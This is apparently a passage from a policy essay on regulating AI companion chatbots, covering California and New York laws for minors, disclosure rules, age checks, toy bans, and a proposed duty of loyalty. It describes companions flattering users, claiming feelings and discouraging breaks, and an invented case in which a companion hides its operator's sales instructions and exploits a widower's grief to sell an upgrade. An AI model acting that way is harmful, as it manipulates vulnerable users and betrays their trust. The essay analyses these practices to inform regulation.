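In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for violating the GDPR. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did too little to check ages. A company that corrected these basic failures could lawfully collect the same private information.

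California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, takes a simpler approach for under-18s. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company may not sell a child's personal information from a companion or use what the child says about themselves to target adverts. Neither rule has an exception for consent.

The advertising rule has other exceptions. A company may still base labelled adverts on an interest in a product that the child mentioned in the same session. The law's limits on advertising within a conversation do not cover recommendations that the child explicitly asks for, so a child who asks which game to buy could get a sponsored answer. That answer would presumably need a label if it counts as advertising. The large effects in the e-book experiment also occurred among people who had asked for a recommendation.

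Laws like these do more to keep a user's secrets from being used against her than to make a chatbot's political arguments less persuasive.

### Telling users that it is a machine

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide or self-harm. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

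Washington's law goes furthest on disclosure, because companies must stop their chatbots from telling any user that they are human. Colorado restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as doctors, dietitians or lawyers, which could prevent some unearned trust. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion if they can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful conversations, a demanding standard because the software can discuss nearly anything.

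Adults get much less protection. California's first companion law, SB 243, passed in October 2025, requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). New York's first law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires clear and regular reminders, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions*. Both laws require companies to direct users in crisis to help.

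These disclosures respond to the worry that users cannot recognise influence, but they reveal the wrong fact. All twelve laws require disclosure that the user is dealing with an AI, but this shared duty does not cover whether somebody has paid for the AI's advice or told it to change the user's mind.

Lawmakers wrote the rules on suicide mainly in response to deaths, rather than to evidence about how chatbots affect opinions or purchases. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager from California, brought a similar case against OpenAI. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

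These are allegations, and a court would have to decide what caused each death. Even if the families prove their claims, the cases would provide little evidence of how easily a companion could sell an ordinary person a product. But the lawsuits could still reduce companies' incentive to encourage attachment, because a company that loses might have to pay far more than it earns from a lonely user's subscription.

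### Design rules for children

Lawmakers have found it easier to list specific behaviours than to ban manipulation by name. The original version of a 2025 California bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a narrower version because he feared it could lead companies to bar minors entirely, Newsday (2025) reports. The following year he signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported.

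New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, lists twelve barred features. The text is in New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). The two laws overlap, but each covers things the other leaves out:

| | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off by default, and only a parent can turn it on, with some flexibility from age 16 | No use of health or personal details from an earlier session or more than 12 hours old |
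| Flattery | Reasonable measures against praise out of proportion to the context | None allowed |
| Feelings and friendship | Reasonable measures against claims to have emotions or a special understanding of the child | No suggestion of human emotions or of a personal or professional relationship |
| Opinions | No specific rule | No "personal opinions" or emotional appeals |
| Selling | Reasonable measures against presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship, and no adverts targeted using personal details from chats | No specific rule |
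| Time | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day | No limit |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |

New York bars chatbots from encouraging children to keep conversations secret or isolate themselves from others. California requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks. This should cover the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found companions using when users say goodbye. Both laws also deal with self-harm and sexual content.

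Most of these rules apply whether or not the behaviour influences the user. A companion that tells a child it loves her breaks New York's law even if she doesn't take it seriously. This approach fits the view that exploiting a trusting relationship is wrong in itself. It also means regulators don't have to prove what a child would otherwise have done.

California's time limits address the concern that influence grows with exposure, but they still allow two hours a day, or 730 hours a year. That is twice the exposure at which companions already looked so different from canvassers. The rules on memory, like a company's own decision to store less, are more likely to reduce flattery than attachment.

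Some of New York's rules would also prevent helpful behaviour. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she is allergic to nuts, then asks it for a biscuit recipe two days later. Read literally, the rule on health information forbids the chatbot from taking her allergy into account. California avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety. New York's ban on implying a professional relationship might also stop a chatbot from acting as a French tutor, and its ban on posing as a character who is alive could rule out an interview with Cleopatra for a history lesson.

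The law covers nearly any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. It exempts chatbots for research and technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other subjects. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a statement on an earlier version from the Business Council, a New York business group, warned that the bill would cut minors off from educational and general-purpose tools. Companies have an interest in making that argument, but a cautious company might in fact cut minors off.

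"Flattery" is the clearest example of a vague term. It covers calling a child's wrong answer brilliant but not confirming a right one, and it may or may not cover "What a thoughtful question". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law's broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California's wording is better here, because whether praise is proportionate depends on what the child has done.

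New York's attorney general can issue regulations that define the law's terms more precisely. This matters because the penalties can be large and the law does not define what counts as a single violation. If every flattering message counted as one, ten messages to one child could cost a company up to $250,000. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

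California relies more on inspection. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a companion, and an independent auditor must check their compliance every two years. But companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most dedicated companion apps. The audit reports are confidential once they reach the attorney general, though companies must publish summaries. Families can sue for actual harm, but financial harm must exceed $1,000, so a family could not sue on that basis if a companion talked their child into a $50 purchase.

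SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in the timetable. It removes the extra duties towards minors in California's first law, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. Unless another provision preserves them, those duties will lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before their replacements begin.

### Age checks and free speech

To apply rules for children, companies need to know which users are children. For BEUC's report, testers tried to join Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI with an age below the minimum. Both refused, then accepted the same email address when the testers gave an older age, though Character.AI made them take an extra step or clear their browser data. Replika blocked the address. When testers later hinted in conversation that they were younger than they had claimed, only Replika asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

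New York will not let companies take a user's word that they are an adult. Anyone who wants a companion with features barred for minors must pass an age check, which places some of the burden of protecting children on adults. People who confide in a chatbot about an affair or an illness have good reason not to want their identity linked to those conversations. Companies must offer more than one age-check method, including one that does not use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

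California lets companies check a user's age with information from their device or app store, or skip the check and give everyone the protections meant for children. The second option also protects adults, though some may resent losing features they enjoy.

The free-speech objection is strongest against New York's ban on chatbots expressing opinions. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children also have a right to receive ideas. New York's rule looks similar, since it would let a chatbot describe a book to a teenager but not call it a favourite. The state could reply that a machine has no favourites, so the rule only prevents a kind of deception. Limits on memory and time should be easier to defend because they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

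In 2025, the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites, but most conversations with AI companions are lawful for minors. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's lawsuit proceed and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

A similar dispute has arisen over California's separate law on addictive social media features for under-16s. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, urged Newsom to veto it, arguing that its definition of "addictive features" was so broad that the law would cut young people off from important information.

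### Banning the toys

California was the first state to enact a ban on talking toys that contain companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, after it passed the Senate by 40 votes to none and the Assembly by 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). New York's legislature had passed its own ban in June, but Governor Hochul did not sign it until 24 November.

The two bans cover different ages and periods. California's ban covers the manufacture and sale of toys meant for children under 16, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). It has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, and it expires on 1 January 2031. New York's ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under. New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) sets it to begin 90 days after signing, on 22 February 2027, and to last five years.

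New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that a toy injured anyone. In California, people who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

*Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that, at the signing, Hochul accused the toys of "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and of explicit talk. The toy tests support the complaints about harmful and explicit talk, but none measured whether a toy had planted an idea in a child's mind. As a protection against persuasion, the ban is therefore a precaution. Precaution is easier to justify for young children than for adults, because a four-year-old cannot weigh the risk and can play with something else.

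Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that a temporary ban only postpones the question of how to make the toys safe. In a statement from his office, the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, says the delay gives lawmakers time to write better rules. The delay will help only if someone uses the time well, and neither law sets up any research. New York's ban on distributing the toys might also stop researchers from giving them to families in a trial.

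Reason Foundation also objected that an earlier version, which covered toys for under-18s, would include educational products. The lower age limit partly addresses this, but a toy that teaches Spanish and remembers a child's progress could still be banned.

A toy with no memory might not count as a companion chatbot under California law, which defines one as a chatbot that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A plastic dinosaur that answers questions about fossils and forgets each conversation arguably does neither. If courts agree, the law would not cover such toys, which are much like the ones many parents wanted. But a manufacturer could also remove a toy's memory and still have it tell children that it loves them.

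The bans cover toys, so a child can still talk to a similar character on a tablet, where the design rules for chatbots apply. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* (2026) reported in June that a federal bill to regulate the toys had been introduced and that one in Maryland had died.

### A lonely adult and a paid upgrade

An invented case illustrates the gaps. Alan, a 61-year-old widower, talks to a free AI companion every night. Its operator has told it to sell a premium plan for $20 a month. One evening Alan says he can't bear the house since his wife died. The companion replies that it feels close to him too, and that on the premium plan it would never have to forget what he tells it about her. It doesn't mention its instructions, and Alan subscribes.

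| Law | What it probably forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The pitch, if it is likely to cause significant harm | Charging a lonely man a modest monthly fee |
| GDPR | Using his grief to sell to him without a legal basis | Making the same pitch to every user |
| EU consumer law | Knowingly exploiting his bereavement, or misleading him about the plan | Open selling by a companion he is fond of |
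| California's companion laws | Nothing, unless the operator gives adults the children's protections | The whole pitch |
| New York's companion laws | Nothing, if it reminds him that it is an AI | The whole pitch |
| General US consumer law | False claims that affect his decision | Emotional pressure without a false claim |

European consumer law gives Alan the most protection. The operator could argue that its commercial purpose was obvious because a premium plan plainly costs money. It would find it harder to explain why the companion answered a remark about his wife's death with a sales pitch. A regulator would still have to show that grief had impaired his judgement and that the operator knew about it. The operator might deny knowing, on the grounds that no employee had read the conversation.

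In California, Alan's protection depends on how the operator chooses to handle age. If it checks ages and knows he is an adult, it can let the companion frame a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship. If it instead gives everyone the children's protections, it must take reasonable measures to prevent that pitch.

General American consumer law forbids deceptive practices, so Alan might have a case if the companion's claim to feel close to him influenced his decision. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this law nationally, ordered seven companies to explain how their companions affect children and how the companies make money from engagement. The inquiry gathers information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Levy reported in October 2026 that Congress had done little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to.

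In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules on human-like AI that covered adults as well as children. The draft barred companies from designing products to create dependence and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

Lawmakers have good reasons to treat adults differently from children. Alan may value his companion, and a law that stopped it from expressing affection would take away something he chose. A narrower rule could allow affection but prohibit a companion from claiming to have feelings when it is selling something, and require it to disclose payments and sales instructions. American courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and give no protection to misleading advertising, so such a rule should be easier to defend than New York's ban on opinions.

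### A duty of loyalty

Some writers want to regulate the relationship between companies and their users. The law requires doctors and lawyers, who learn their clients' secrets, to put those clients' interests ahead of their own. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a similar duty of loyalty for companies that hold personal data. Schneier also wants providers of AI assistants to have duties like these.

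Under such a duty, Alan's companion could tell him about the premium plan, but it could not time the pitch for when he was grieving or use his memories of his wife to sell it. If he asked and the free plan met his needs, the companion would have to tell him so. The duty would also apply beyond purchases. An operator that secretly steered users towards its preferred candidate would breach it by using their trust for its own purposes, even if none of them changed their vote.

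This is the most direct legal response to the complaint about false friends. It also gives operators less reason to exploit their influence, however large or small that influence is.

It is hard to decide what loyalty requires. If Ruth wants her companion to agree with everything she says, loyalty might require disappointing her, and someone would have to judge what was good for her. A narrower duty would forbid only conflicts of interest, in which the operator gains at the user's expense. That would cover the hidden sponsor and the plea not to cancel, but it would do little about flattery that the user enjoys and the operator sincerely believes is helpful.

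The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected that a company cannot be loyal to users while its directors owe a duty to shareholders who profit from keeping users engaged. Doctors in profit-making hospitals face a similar conflict, and their duty to patients still binds them. But doctors earn fees for treatment, while a company offering a free companion may earn money only from advertising or upgrades. A strict duty of loyalty could end some free services, and people with little money would lose the most.

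Political speech is harder to regulate. Some people might want a companion that argues for socialism or Catholicism, and the state should not forbid that. A duty of loyalty could allow it if the user had knowingly chosen those views, and prohibit only hidden agendas. Courts might still object to judges deciding whether a chatbot's political advice was loyal.

Enforcement would depend on access to the operator's records. A court could examine contracts, instructions and training rewards to see whether the operator had put its own interests first. That would be easier than proving that Alan would have kept his $20 if the companion had said something else.
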